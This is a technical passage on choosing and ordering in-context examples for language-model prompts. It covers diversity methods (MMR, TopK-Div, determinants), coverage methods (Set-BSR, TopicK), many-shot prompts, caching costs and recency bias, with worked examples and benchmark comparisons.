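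Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, use a calendar assistant to show how choosing examples by similarity alone can fail. The model has to turn "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow" into a short program. Similarity retrieval finds two paraphrases, "Add a meeting with Jim tomorrow" and "Add an appointment with Jim for tomorrow". Neither shows how to look up someone's manager, and the model's program leaves that step out. When a request to schedule a meeting with Doug and his boss replaces one of the paraphrases, the model includes the lookup.

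### Diversity and coverage

The request about Doug makes the set more diverse and improves its coverage, but more diversity doesn't always mean better coverage. Suppose the prompt already contains "Add an appointment with Jim for tomorrow". "Turn off the kitchen lights" has almost nothing in common with that example, so adding it would give a more diverse pair than adding the request about Doug. But it shows nothing that the query requires, while the request about Doug supplies the missing step.

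A rule for diversity can work from ordinary embeddings because diversity depends only on the chosen examples. Coverage also depends on the query, so a rule for it needs some way to list what the query requires, which takes more work and can go wrong.

### Penalising repetition

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998 for search results and summaries, chooses examples one at a time. It rewards similarity to the query and penalises similarity to the closest example already chosen. With S as the set chosen so far and s as the similarity score, it picks the example **x** with the highest value of

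α s(**q**, **x**) − (1 − α) max s(**x**, **x′**), with the maximum over **x′** in S.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the penalty disappears and the rule becomes top-k retrieval.

Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, use a close relative that they call TopK-Div. It replaces the maximum with an average:

α s(**q**, **x**) + (1 − α) [1 − (1/|S|) Σ s(**x**, **x′**)], with the sum over **x′** in S.

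MMR and TopK-Div both take the example most similar to the query first. They also pick the same second example, because the maximum and the average of a single number are the same, but later picks can differ. Suppose the set has four examples, and a candidate has a similarity of 0.97 to one of them and 0.10 to each of the others. MMR bases its penalty on the maximum, 0.97, while TopK-Div uses the average, 0.32. TopK-Div therefore penalizes a near-copy less as the rest of the set grows.

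Suppose the shop now wants the model to list every department that should act on a message. A customer writes, "My parcel never came and I want my money back." The retriever has already chosen message A, "My parcel never came", which has a similarity of 0.90 to the query. It now has to choose between B and C, with these made-up similarities:

| Candidate | Similarity to the query | Similarity to A | TopK-Div score, α = 0.5 | TopK-Div score, α = 0.9 |
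|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: My parcel hasn't come | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.455 | 0.795 |
| C: I want my money back | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.650 | 0.690 |

B's score is 0.88α + 0.03(1 − α), and C's is 0.70α + 0.60(1 − α). B's similarity to the query is 0.18 higher than C's, while C's dissimilarity to A is 0.57 higher than B's, so the scores are equal at α = 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.18) = 0.76. The rule selects C, which adds the Billing part of the request, when α is below 0.76, and B when it is above.

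Neither rule reliably blocks duplicates. An exact copy of A would score 0.90α, which is higher than C's score whenever α is above 0.75. A developer who uses a high α should remove exact copies from the bank first.

Xiao and colleagues also test a method they call Div, which selects a diverse core of 100 examples to search. It starts with a random example and repeatedly adds the one least similar, on average, to those already in the core. Each query then gets its k nearest examples from the core. The system builds the core only once, so each search takes very little time, but the core may lack the examples closest to a particular query.

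*TraceICL* (2026), a method for prompts that combine images and text, replaces MMR's query-similarity term with a measure of how much each candidate changes the model's predicted answer. This takes one model run per candidate. The measure also doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, so an example that moves the model from the right answer to a wrong one can score well.

### Determinants

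A determinant scores the whole set at once. Write the similarities between all pairs of chosen examples in a square table L_S, with ones on the diagonal. For two examples with similarity s, its determinant is

det(L_S) = 1 − s².

This is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two embeddings form, so it is zero when they are identical. In the shop's case, A and B give 1 − 0.97² = 0.059, while A and C give 1 − 0.40² = 0.84. Choosing C instead of B therefore makes the determinant 14 times as large.

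A determinantal point process turns this score into a probability. The probability of choosing S is det(L_S) / det(L + I), where L is the similarity table for the whole bank and I is a table of the same size with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. So far the query plays no part. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, add a relevance score r_i for each example and maximise

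(1/λ) Σ r_i + ln det(L_S), with the sum over the examples in S.

A small λ puts more weight on relevance. The table uses similarity to the query as the relevance score and leaves out A's contribution, which is the same for both pairs. The three values of λ are those Ye and colleagues tried.

| λ | A with B: 0.88/λ − 2.83 | A with C: 0.70/λ − 0.17 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.17 | 69.83 | B |
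| 0.05 | 14.77 | 13.83 | B |
| 0.1 | 5.97 | 6.83 | C |

The choice changes at λ ≈ 0.068. Unlike the two rules above, this one never selects an exact copy at any weight, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Finding the best set of k examples under this score is too slow for a large bank. Ye and colleagues first retrieve the 100 or so closest examples, then repeatedly add the one that raises the score most until they have k. On one sentiment dataset, the full retrieval run took 36 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for top-k.

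Their method, CEIL, also trains the encoder on whole sets:

1. For each training case, retrieve the 100 closest examples and draw 50 random sets of 16 from them.
2. Put each set in a prompt and record the probability that the language model gives to the correct output.
3. Starting from EPR's encoder, train the embeddings so that sets with higher probabilities get higher determinant scores.

These are the average scores over 12 datasets with GPT-Neo:

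| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random examples | 30.68 |
| BERT embeddings, top-k | 45.65 |
| BERT embeddings, determinant | 45.43 |
| EPR | 53.37 |
| CEIL | 56.76 |

With untrained BERT embeddings, selecting by determinant did slightly worse than top-k. CEIL gained 3.4 points over EPR, but most of that seems to come from CEIL's training. On six of the datasets, Ye and colleagues tested each trained encoder with both selection methods. EPR's encoder averaged 56.7 with top-k, while CEIL's averaged 60.3 with top-k and 60.7 with the determinant.

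CEIL helped most on queries that combine skills from different areas, such as "organize an event with my manager". On one set of such queries, Codex scored 49.72% with BERT top-k, 48.06% with EPR and 55.28% with CEIL. On queries from a single area, the three methods scored between 80.83% and 81.39%.

### Covering what the query requires

Gupta and colleagues optimise coverage directly. They list the aspects of the query and give each one credit for the best example of it in the set:

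coverage(**q**, S) = Σ_a max c(a, **x**), with the maximum over **x** in S.

Here c(a, **x**) measures how well example **x** shows aspect a. Suppose the calendar query has three aspects, with these made-up scores:

| Example | Inviting Jim | Finding a manager | Setting the date | Total alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a meeting with Jim tomorrow | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Add an appointment with Jim for tomorrow | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
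| Schedule a meeting with Doug and his boss for next week | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Ranking the examples separately selects the two paraphrases. Together they still cover only 2.2, because the second adds no coverage. Either paraphrase together with the request about Doug covers 1.0 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.9.

Gupta and colleagues treat every word piece of the query as an aspect, so nobody has to write a list of aspects for each query. They score each aspect by its closest match in the example, similar to the word-level coverage used earlier to choose cases for labelling. Their method, Set-BSR, repeatedly adds the example that increases the total score most. When no example increases it, the method starts covering the query again from scratch, and it continues until it has k examples. This greedy search provably reaches a fixed fraction of the best possible coverage.

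The experiments covered 15 datasets and seven language models. Ranking examples one at a time with the word-level score beat cosine similarity by up to 8 points on average on tasks that turn language into formal structures, and by up to 15 on the other tasks. Choosing examples as a set improved results further on the formal-structure tasks, especially when the test inputs combined familiar parts in new ways. With Codex, Set-BSR beat cosine similarity by 17 points on average. Some of that gain comes from comparing words instead of whole sentences, so the 17 points overstate the benefit of choosing examples as a set.

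TopicK, the method that Kweon and colleagues propose, covers topics instead of words. GPT-4o labels the main topics of each example in the bank, and a small network learns to predict topics from an embedding. The developers also run the answering model on the bank without examples to estimate how well it knows each topic. For topic t, let u_t be its importance to the query, v_t its presence in an example and m_t the model's accuracy on it. The example's relevance is

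Σ_t u_t v_t / m_t,

plus a weighted cosine similarity. Dividing by m_t favours topics on which the model is weak. After each choice, v_t counts only the topic coverage that an example would add to the set.

One science question asks what organisms that mainly eat plants are called. The network rates the topics carnivore, omnivore and herbivore at 0.91, 0.90 and 0.87. Dividing these ratings by the answering model's accuracies on the topics, 0.72, 0.85 and 0.75, gives weights of 1.26, 1.06 and 1.16. TopicK's first three examples are about carnivores, herbivores and omnivores, in that order. The perplexity of the correct answer, "herbivore", falls from 2.87 without examples to 2.15, 1.63 and 1.37 with one, two and three examples.

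Kweon and colleagues compared the methods with eight examples per prompt and the same frozen encoder. For CEIL they used only the determinant, without its training. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Percent correct | Top-k | Determinant | Set-BSR | TopicK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.59 | 66.68 | 67.49 | 68.63 |
| SciQ | 92.90 | 93.30 | 94.40 | 95.20 |
| QNLI | 77.95 | 78.63 | 79.59 | 81.35 |
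| MNLI | 66.25 | 67.02 | 67.84 | 68.06 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 67.89 | 68.10 | 68.93 | 70.21 |
| Law | 96.30 | 96.80 | 97.35 | 97.60 |
| Average gain over top-k | – | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The methods that measure coverage produced larger gains than the determinant, which measures diversity. The gains are modest but in the same direction on every dataset. On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, TopicK raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score from 77.54% to 84.20%.

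Removing TopicK's penalty for topics already covered lowered Llama 3.2 1B's scores by 1.0 to 1.8 points on three datasets, a large part of TopicK's 2.0- to 3.1-point lead over top-k. Kweon and colleagues also report that top-k sets cover fewer of the required topics and repeat more of them, but this comparison favours TopicK, which optimises topic coverage.

For classification, a set can also cover the possible labels. *Beyond More Context* (2025) combines a score for how evenly a set represents the labels with a penalty for examples that resemble each other. The paper reports that this method recognized users' intentions in conversations better than top-k or MMR did with prompts of the same length.

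### Which tasks benefit

Xiao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the simple rules, using α = 0.5 and a core of 100 examples. They averaged each result over ten example orders or ten random draws. With Llama 3.1 8B and four examples, the percentages correct were:

| Task | Random | Top-k | Varied core (Div) | TopK-Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 91.31 | 94.13 | 91.50 | 92.75 |
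| School science (ARC-Easy) | 84.72 | 86.10 | 85.06 | 85.83 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 71.15 | 72.54 | 71.17 | 72.57 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.24 | 81.99 | 82.14 | 81.74 |
| Altered maths problems (GSM-Plus-Mini) | 66.90 | 65.30 | 66.92 | 66.12 |
| Database queries (GeoQuery) | 12.50 | 62.79 | 33.79 | 71.14 |
| Reading (SQuAD) | 75.95 | 73.51 | 75.66 | 73.28 |
| Reading (SciQ) | 74.00 | 72.70 | 74.47 | 73.87 |

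The clearest result is on GeoQuery, a dataset of questions about US geography. Choosing examples by similarity raised accuracy from 12.50% to 62.79%, and TopK-Div added another 8.35 points. The core of 100 did badly because it left out examples that many queries needed. TopK-Div beat top-k on this dataset by 5.3 to 11.3 points with each of three 7- to 9-billion-parameter models, using either four or eight examples. The advantage persisted with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which gained 10.9 points with four examples.

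Diversity probably helps by improving coverage. Xiao and colleagues called a question hard if a model fine-tuned on the dataset still got it wrong. TopK-Div's average gain was 10.7 points on the hard GeoQuery questions and 5.1 on the easy ones. Harder questions often combine more operations, so it is more wasteful to include a second example of the same operation.

Better embeddings helped even more than diversity. Representing each GeoQuery case by the keywords in its correct answer raised top-k's score with Gemma 2 9B from 61.14% to 79.64%, and TopK-Div reached 84.29% with the same representation. A working system doesn't have the query's answer, but the result suggests improving what the encoder compares before adjusting α.

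On SST-2, top-k beat TopK-Div by 1.38 points, or about 14 of the 1,000 test reviews. It also did better with the other two models, but with eight examples its lead shrank to between 0.1 and 0.3 points. Similar reviews usually have the same sentiment, so including less similar ones helps little.

The reading results are weak evidence for diversity. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, random examples beat top-k by 2.44 points, but TopK-Div scored slightly below top-k. Random examples also won with only one example in the prompt, 68.64% to 67.00%. A single example can't repeat another, so similarity itself seems to have hurt performance on this task, as it did on the reasoning tasks discussed earlier.

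Xiao and colleagues suspected that the similarity scores reflected irrelevant material in the passages, so they used DeepSeek-R1 to cut every passage down to the parts relevant to the answer. With four examples, top-k rose by 2.64 points to 76.15%, while random selection rose by 1.00 to 76.95%. Random selection's lead shrank from 2.44 points to 0.80, which supports their explanation.

On GSM8K, all four methods scored within half a percentage point of one another, or about seven of its 1,319 problems. Selecting purely for diversity, by taking one example from each of four clusters, raised Llama's score to 83.89%. With Mistral 7B, the same method scored 43.90%, well below top-k's 49.28%. These results don't support a general rule that harder tasks need more diversity.

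### When the bank and the queries differ

Xiao and colleagues also drew examples from one dataset and queries from another. On SST-2, the three banks gave Llama 3.1 8B these scores:

| Source of the examples | Top-k | TopK-Div |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 93.90 | 92.40 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.80 | 90.80 |
| Amazon product reviews | 89.50 | 89.60 |

The shift removed top-k's advantage, but TopK-Div's lead of 0.1 points, or one review in 1,000, is too small to be meaningful. On common-sense questions, TopK-Div led by 1.0 point when the examples came from school science, compared with 0.4 when the bank matched the queries.

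For maths, the researchers used the easier GSM8K problems as examples for 500 harder ones from PRM800K. They tested four models with four and eight examples. Averaged over those eight combinations, the models solved 48.2% of the problems with the varied core, 47.6% with random examples, 47.3% with top-k and 47.2% with TopK-Div. (The paper's own averages are higher because they divide the sum of the eight results by six.) When the examples also came from PRM800K, top-k and TopK-Div both averaged about 48.7%, roughly two points above the other methods. Similarity was therefore less useful here when the bank was poorly matched to the test problems, and adding some diversity at the last step didn't recover the loss.

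The gains on GeoQuery were larger when the bank lacked the query structures needed for the test. With CodeLlama 34B and four examples, TopK-Div raised accuracy from 63.57% to 72.50% on the standard split, from 43.51% to 56.72% on a split with new query structures, and from 30.23% to 44.55% on a split with longer queries. The bank can still contain parts of these unfamiliar queries, and a diverse set is more likely to include several of them.

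### A theory of diversity beyond coverage

Xiao and colleagues use a simplified model to argue that diversity can help even when the examples already cover the query. A list of zeros and ones marks the skills that each problem involves. Each skill has an unknown value, and the correct output is the sum of the values involved. From the examples, the language model infers the set of values with the smallest sum of squares that fits their outputs. Its squared error on a query **q** is

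[(**θ** − E⁺E**θ**) · **q**]²,

where **θ** holds the true values and each row of E is an example. The matrix E⁺ is E's pseudoinverse, so E⁺E**θ** is the part of the values that the examples reveal.

In their first case, no example shows more than half of the skills the query needs. Many examples show exactly half and tie as the most similar, so top-k may pick two whose skills overlap. TopK-Div does better because it picks two with complementary halves, which together cover all the skills.

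In the second case, suppose a query needs skills 1, 2 and 3, each worth 0.5, so the correct answer is 1.5. One pair of examples involves skills {1, 2, X} and {2, 3, X}, where X is irrelevant to the query, and both outputs are 1.5. The smallest values that fit them are 0.3 for skills 1 and 3 and 0.6 for skills 2 and X, so the model predicts 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.2. If the second example involves a different irrelevant skill, Y, instead of X, the fitted values are 0.375 for skills 1 and 3 and 0.75 for skill 2, and the model correctly predicts 1.5.

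Both pairs cover all three required skills. The first pair misleads the model because X appears in every example, so the model attributes part of the result to X. If the skill values are random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected squared error is 0.21 with the repeated X and 0.08 with X and Y.

This is a plausible reason to avoid examples that share an irrelevant feature, but it doesn't explain the main experiments. The proof for the second case requires α to be at least 1 − 1/l, where l is the number of skills the query needs. With three skills, α must be at least 0.67, but Xiao and colleagues used 0.5. The assumption about how the model learns comes from transformers trained on linear regression, a very different setting from Llama writing database queries.

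Their simulation results are also mixed. With three skills per problem and a bank of 1,000, both methods covered every query. TopK-Div had lower error with eight examples (0.23 against 0.43) but slightly higher error with four (0.18 against 0.15). The researchers say it remains unclear why diversity helps beyond coverage.

### How small the differences can be

In *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) tested MMR on four classification datasets with three language models. To choose k examples, they retrieved 3k candidates with either TF-IDF or Sentence-BERT, then selected from these with MMR. They tuned α and k for each combination on separate validation data. They measured performance with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for perfect classification.

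MMR beat plain similarity in 15 of the 24 comparisons and tied in two. Ten of the 24 scores changed by less than 1% in either direction. The paper marks six improvements as statistically significant, including one of only 0.0012.

The largest effects aren't consistent either. On TREC's question types, MMR raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 from 0.760 to 0.827 with TF-IDF but lowered it from 0.761 to 0.728 with Sentence-BERT. On grammatical judgments, the small Phi-2 model's score rose from 0.328 to 0.360 with Sentence-BERT, but some of that gain may come from having more examples, because the tuned number also rose from one to ten.

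With a single example, MMR should choose the same one as plain similarity, because there is no earlier choice to repeat. Yet in one such comparison the two F1 scores were 0.565 and 0.550. Something other than diversity must have caused this difference, so it gives a rough idea of the noise. It is as large as many of the reported gains.

Xiao and colleagues' figures need similar caution. Their standard deviations, usually below one point, measure how much results vary between example orders or random draws, but not the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of queries. That uncertainty is about 2.7 points per score for 280 GeoQuery questions at an accuracy near 70%, and about 1.4 points for 1,000 SQuAD questions near 75%. Comparing methods on the same questions removes some of it, but a difference of a few tenths of a point is still not a sound reason to prefer a method.

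*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that MMR consistently lowered ranking quality in document search over single-domain collections. The paper measures ranking quality by how close relevant documents are to the top, so avoiding repetition does little to raise the score. A developer choosing examples should instead judge the set by the model's answers.

### Choosing α for a task

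The best starting value depends mainly on whether one close example can show everything the query needs.

| Situation | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Similar inputs usually share one label, as with sentiment or simple routing | α = 1 |
| The output combines several parts, as with database queries or multi-step commands | α = 0.5 |
| The bank comes from a different source than the queries | Compare α = 0.5 with α = 1 |
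| Random examples do as well as top-k | Change what the encoder compares, or select by usefulness |

These starting points fit what Ye and colleagues found when they varied λ. Relevance mattered more for sentiment, and diversity for formal queries and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. When MMR helped in Kapuriya and colleagues' tests, the best α was usually 0.5 or higher.

A coarse search is enough to tune α. For document search with MMR, *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) tried only 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 on each dataset. A developer can do the same with labelled queries, adding α = 1 as the baseline and keeping k and the order of examples fixed.

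The number of labelled queries limits how small a difference such a test can detect. If only one of the two settings is correct on 10% of N queries, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.10/N), or 1.4 percentage points with 500 queries. A gain as large as GeoQuery's would be clear with that many queries, but detecting a true one-point gain four times out of five would take nearly 8,000.

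For many tasks the exact value of α hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues compared average accuracy on two small models for α from 0.6 to 1.0 and for α from 0.1 to 0.5. The higher range was better by 0.42 points on SST-2 and 0.07 on CommonsenseQA, and worse by 0.35 on SQuAD and 0.53 on SciQ.

A tuned α is also specific to the encoder it was tuned with. The switching point in the shop's example depends on how much B and C differ in their similarity to the query and in their similarity to A. If a new encoder halves both differences, the switching point stays at α = 0.76. If it halves only the difference in similarity to the query, the switching point rises to 0.86, and a system with α set to 0.8 changes its choice from B to C.

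Using a single α for every query is a compromise. The shop may receive both "Where is my order?" and "My parcel never came and I want my money back." Two similar examples may be ideal for the first message, but the second needs one about delivery and one about refunds. Coverage methods can adapt because they choose examples based on what each query requires, but they depend on identifying those requirements correctly.

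## How many examples to show, and in what order

GPT-3's prompts had room for a few dozen short examples at most. By 2024 some models accepted a million tokens or more, enough for thousands of examples. A developer can now skip retrieval and put one large fixed set, or the whole bank, in every prompt.

### Does retrieval still help with hundreds of examples?

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, compared BM25 retrieval with random examples on five classification datasets, using 250 test queries from each. Three of their models were versions of Llama 2 7B with different context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The table gives the best accuracy at any number of examples that fitted:

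| Dataset (number of labels) | 4,000 tokens, random | 4,000 tokens, BM25 | 80,000 tokens, random | 80,000 tokens, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (6) | 82.3 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 94.3 |
| TREC, fine labels (50) | 61.4 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 83.9 |
| NLU (68) | 76.9 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| Banking-77 (77) | 56.4 | 93.2 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Clinic-150 (151) | 60.9 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 93.8 |

A larger context window helped random selection far more than retrieval. On Banking-77, BM25's lead over random examples fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500. Retrieval within 4,000 tokens still beat random selection within 80,000 tokens on four of the five datasets. However, with 250 queries, each score has a standard error of about two points, so only the lead on Banking-77 is clear.

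Probability explains much of the narrowing. If Banking-77's 77 intents were equally common, eight random examples would include the query's intent only 10% of the time. A set of 500 would contain six or seven examples of it on average and miss it about once in 700 queries. The model can then find the relevant examples itself. Bertsch and colleagues tested this idea by letting each example attend only to nearby examples, while the query could still attend to all of them. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of the usual performance. Part of the narrowing also comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers filled the remaining places at random when BM25 ran out of examples that shared a word with the query.

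In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) found even less benefit from selecting examples. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. With 64 examples, choosing by embedding similarity significantly beat random choice in 5 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset, and choosing for diversity did so in 7. Chance alone could produce two or three significant wins out of 54. Choosing by similarity did help when prompts contained only a few examples.

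Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Refract ICL*, reached the opposite conclusion with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the two datasets for which they plotted the comparison, one of airline requests and one of medical texts, retrieved sets still beat random ones with up to 2,000 examples. They also published scores for smaller sets on three tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Examples | Random | TF-IDF | Trained multi-task retriever |
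|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting counterfactual statements | 1 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| | 10 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| | 100 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Marking details in airline requests | 1 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| | 10 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| | 100 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Translating documentation into Japanese | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| | 10 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| | 100 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

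On the first two tasks, TF-IDF beat the trained retriever and, at these sizes, matched or beat a second one, T5x. On translation, TF-IDF did worse than the first trained retriever. The paper lists identical translation scores for TF-IDF and T5x at every size with both Gemini models, which looks like a copying error.

These results conflict with the earlier ones less than the conclusions suggest. As the number of examples rose from 1 to 100, TF-IDF's lead over random selection shrank from 0.15 to 0.02 on counterfactual statements and from 0.07 to 0.04 on airline requests. It grew only on translation, from 0.10 to 0.12. A random set soon includes every label of a small classification task but can't include every phrase a translator might need. Documentation also tends to repeat phrases, so retrieval can find close matches. Baek and colleagues translated more varied sentences, which may be why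 similarity helped them so little.

Adding more examples can also make performance worse. Akula and colleagues report that Flan-PaLM 2, which has a window of 8,000 tokens, got worse beyond about 10 examples, and that the first Gemini, which has a window of 32,000, got worse beyond about 30. On airline requests, with examples retrieved by TF-IDF, Flan-PaLM 2's score fell from 0.83 with 10 examples to 0.16 with 30. The models that Baek and colleagues tested generally got worse once the prompt filled more than a quarter of the window, although the researchers reached some of those lengths by repeating examples.

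None of these comparisons used a model released in 2026. *Seeing the Unseen*, from March 2026, found that retrieval kept a substantial lead over random selection at the larger values of k, but it used a Mistral model. Song and colleagues found that better selection added little for two newer, much stronger models, so selection may now matter less even in short prompts. However, their test compared two retrieval methods and had no random baseline.

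### Repeating the hard examples

Akula and colleagues' own method, Refract ICL, uses the extra space to draw attention to the examples that the model finds hard:

1. Ask the model to answer each chosen example without any help, and keep its guess.
2. Mark the examples it gets wrong as hard.
3. Write all the examples into the prompt, each with the model's guess beside the correct output.
4. Repeat the hard examples, with their guesses, at the end.

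If the model sorts "The courier left my package in the rain" into Billing, the prompt shows that guess beside the correct department, Delivery, and then repeats the whole case. Because a language model processes text in order, the repetition lets it process each example using all the others, instead of only the ones before it.

With 100 examples, adding the method to a label-balancing version of TF-IDF raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on 9 of 11 datasets, by 0.01 to 0.04. In a separate test, leaving out the repetition lowered five scores by 0.01 to 0.03 and left the other six unchanged, so the guesses may account for much of the benefit. With few examples, the method lowered the older Gemini's scores on some tasks by more than 0.2.

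### Tokens, caching and cost

A language model computes internal values for every token in a prompt and uses them to process later tokens. These values depend only on the text up to that point, so if many prompts begin with the same text, the system can compute the values for this shared prefix once and reuse them. This is called prefix caching. Retrieval normally prevents this reuse, because a different set of examples changes the prompt near the beginning and the model has to process everything after the change again.

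Suppose a prompt has N tokens, of which m are new. The work of comparing tokens with one another is roughly proportional to N² without caching and to m × N with it, because caching leaves only the new tokens to compare with the rest. Caching therefore divides this work by N/m. It divides the rest of the model's work on the prompt by the same factor, because that work is proportional to the number of tokens processed, which falls from N to m.

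In Banking-77, an example averages 27.4 tokens. We assume a query of 20 tokens and, for the last column, that the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens.

| Examples in the prompt | Total tokens | New tokens per query | Token comparisons per query | Cost, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 retrieved | 239 | 239 | 57,000 | 239 |
| 500 fixed, no caching | 13,720 | 13,720 | 188 million | 13,720 |
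| 500 fixed, cached | 13,720 | 20 | 274,000 | 1,390 |
| 500 fixed and cached, then 8 retrieved | 13,939 | 239 | 3.3 million | 1,609 |

Without caching, the 500 fixed examples cost 57 times as much as the 8 retrieved ones. With caching, the fixed set needs only a twelfth as many new tokens as the retrieved set, but at these prices it still costs almost six times as much. The two would cost the same if cached tokens were 98.4% cheaper than new ones. The fixed set needs no encoder or index, which may justify the extra cost for a shop with few messages. It is less attractive when answers are long, because the model attends to the whole prompt for each token it generates.

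Large sets take far more tokens when the examples are long. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, a geometry example with its worked solution is about 30 times as long as a Banking-77 example, so 500 geometry examples would take roughly 400,000 tokens. Adding examples can offset some of this by shortening the model's reasoning. With 128 geometry examples instead of 16, Qwen3 14B wrote 24% fewer tokens of reasoning before answering, and its accuracy rose by about seven points.

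The last row of the table follows a compromise from Golchin, Chen and colleagues' *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025). They put a large fixed set of examples first, so the system can cache it, then add the 20 examples most similar to the query. They tested totals of 50 to 200 examples on four datasets with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The mixed prompts matched or beat prompts of only retrieved examples, at about half the cost with 50 examples and about a tenth with 200.

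Mixing similar and random examples works because the first few similar examples provide most of the benefit. On the 50-label version of TREC, accuracy with retrieved examples hardly changed beyond 50 examples, while accuracy with random ones kept rising. On MetaTool, where the model has to choose the right software tool, using only similar examples was almost no better than using no examples, random examples helped, and the mixture did best.

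Golchin and colleagues also tried choosing the fixed part to suit the expected queries. They clustered the test queries and took the examples nearest the centre of each cluster. This did about as well as random choice overall, and a real system would need a sample of past queries to do it. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) proposes using a small language model to choose a fixed set of examples whose average effect on training is close to that of the full dataset.

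### Why order matters

Each token's only context is the tokens before it, so moving an example changes how the model represents that example and the text after it. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) reports that a very high proportion of its test cases were sensitive to the order of the examples.

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering examples with that of replacing them. They tested ten random sets of 8 to 28 examples, each in ten orders, on GPT-5 nano and on models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights. The standard deviation in accuracy was 1.97 points across orders and 2.25 across sets. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of set (2.34 against 1.98). All the sets were random, so these results don't compare ordering with retrieval, which can change accuracy by far more than two points.

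The best-known order effect is recency bias, a model's tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) traces the idea to a 2021 study of GPT-3 and describes the common response of placing the most similar examples nearest the query. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) measured the effect with four examples per prompt and found that an example's influence on the answer grew steadily the later it appeared.

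Recency can even outweigh similarity. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024), models given similar examples that combined images and text tended to copy the output of the last example rather than that of the most similar one. Placing the most similar example last makes recency and similarity favour the same output, which helps if that output suits the query. In *SMMILE* (Rabow, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a test of medical questions about images, placing the most relevant example last improved results by up to 71%, though medical experts had chosen the examples by hand.

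*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces recency bias inside Qwen3-4B, using sentences from two classes with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". About 90 attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, copy labels from examples in the same class as the query. They give more weight to later examples, with the last getting 1.6 to 2.3 times as much as the first, other things being equal. Another 24 heads work against the most recent label, and when the researchers disabled them, the model was biased towards whichever label came last.

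The two groups of heads balance on average but not in every prompt. Reordering twelve examples left the average score unchanged, but it changed the log-odds of the correct label by more than 1 on half of the prompts. At the average log-odds of 0.68, the correct label has a 66% chance against the other one, and a drop of 1 reduces that to 42%, which is enough to change the answer.

### Order in long prompts

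Order matters less when a classification prompt contains many examples. When Bertsch and colleagues shuffled the examples, the share of predictions that changed was less than half as large with 1,000 examples as with 10. In Baek and colleagues' tests, average classification scores were 53.9% with the most similar examples last, 53.4% with them first and 53.9% in random order. KATE had also found only small differences between orders, with 64 examples.

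Gao and Gao's results suggest why order can matter less when a prompt has more examples. The total attention a head gives to matching examples is roughly fixed, so as their number grows, each one gets a smaller share and its position matters less. They studied prompts with two classes and at most 18 examples, so this is only a possible explanation for prompts with hundreds. On the reasoning tasks discussed earlier, order sensitivity instead grew with the number of examples.

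Sorting by label is an exception. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 Clinic-150 examples by label, accuracy was 25.7 points lower than in a mixed order. A bank exported from a database may already be sorted this way, so a developer should shuffle a large fixed set before caching it.

For a fixed set of examples, a developer can also search for a good order. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders on labelled queries and kept the best. On classification tasks, 16 to 32 orders and about 250 labelled queries were enough to reach 98% of the accuracy of the best order they could have picked. This would take at least 4,000 model runs (16 × 250). An average order already comes fairly close to the best one, so reaching 98% is a smaller gain than it sounds. The best order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another.

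A retrieval system can't search like this for each query, because every query gets a new set of examples. It can only compare general ordering rules, such as most similar first, most similar last and random order. Most similar last is a sensible starting point for short prompts, and in a mixed prompt it also keeps the cached part intact.

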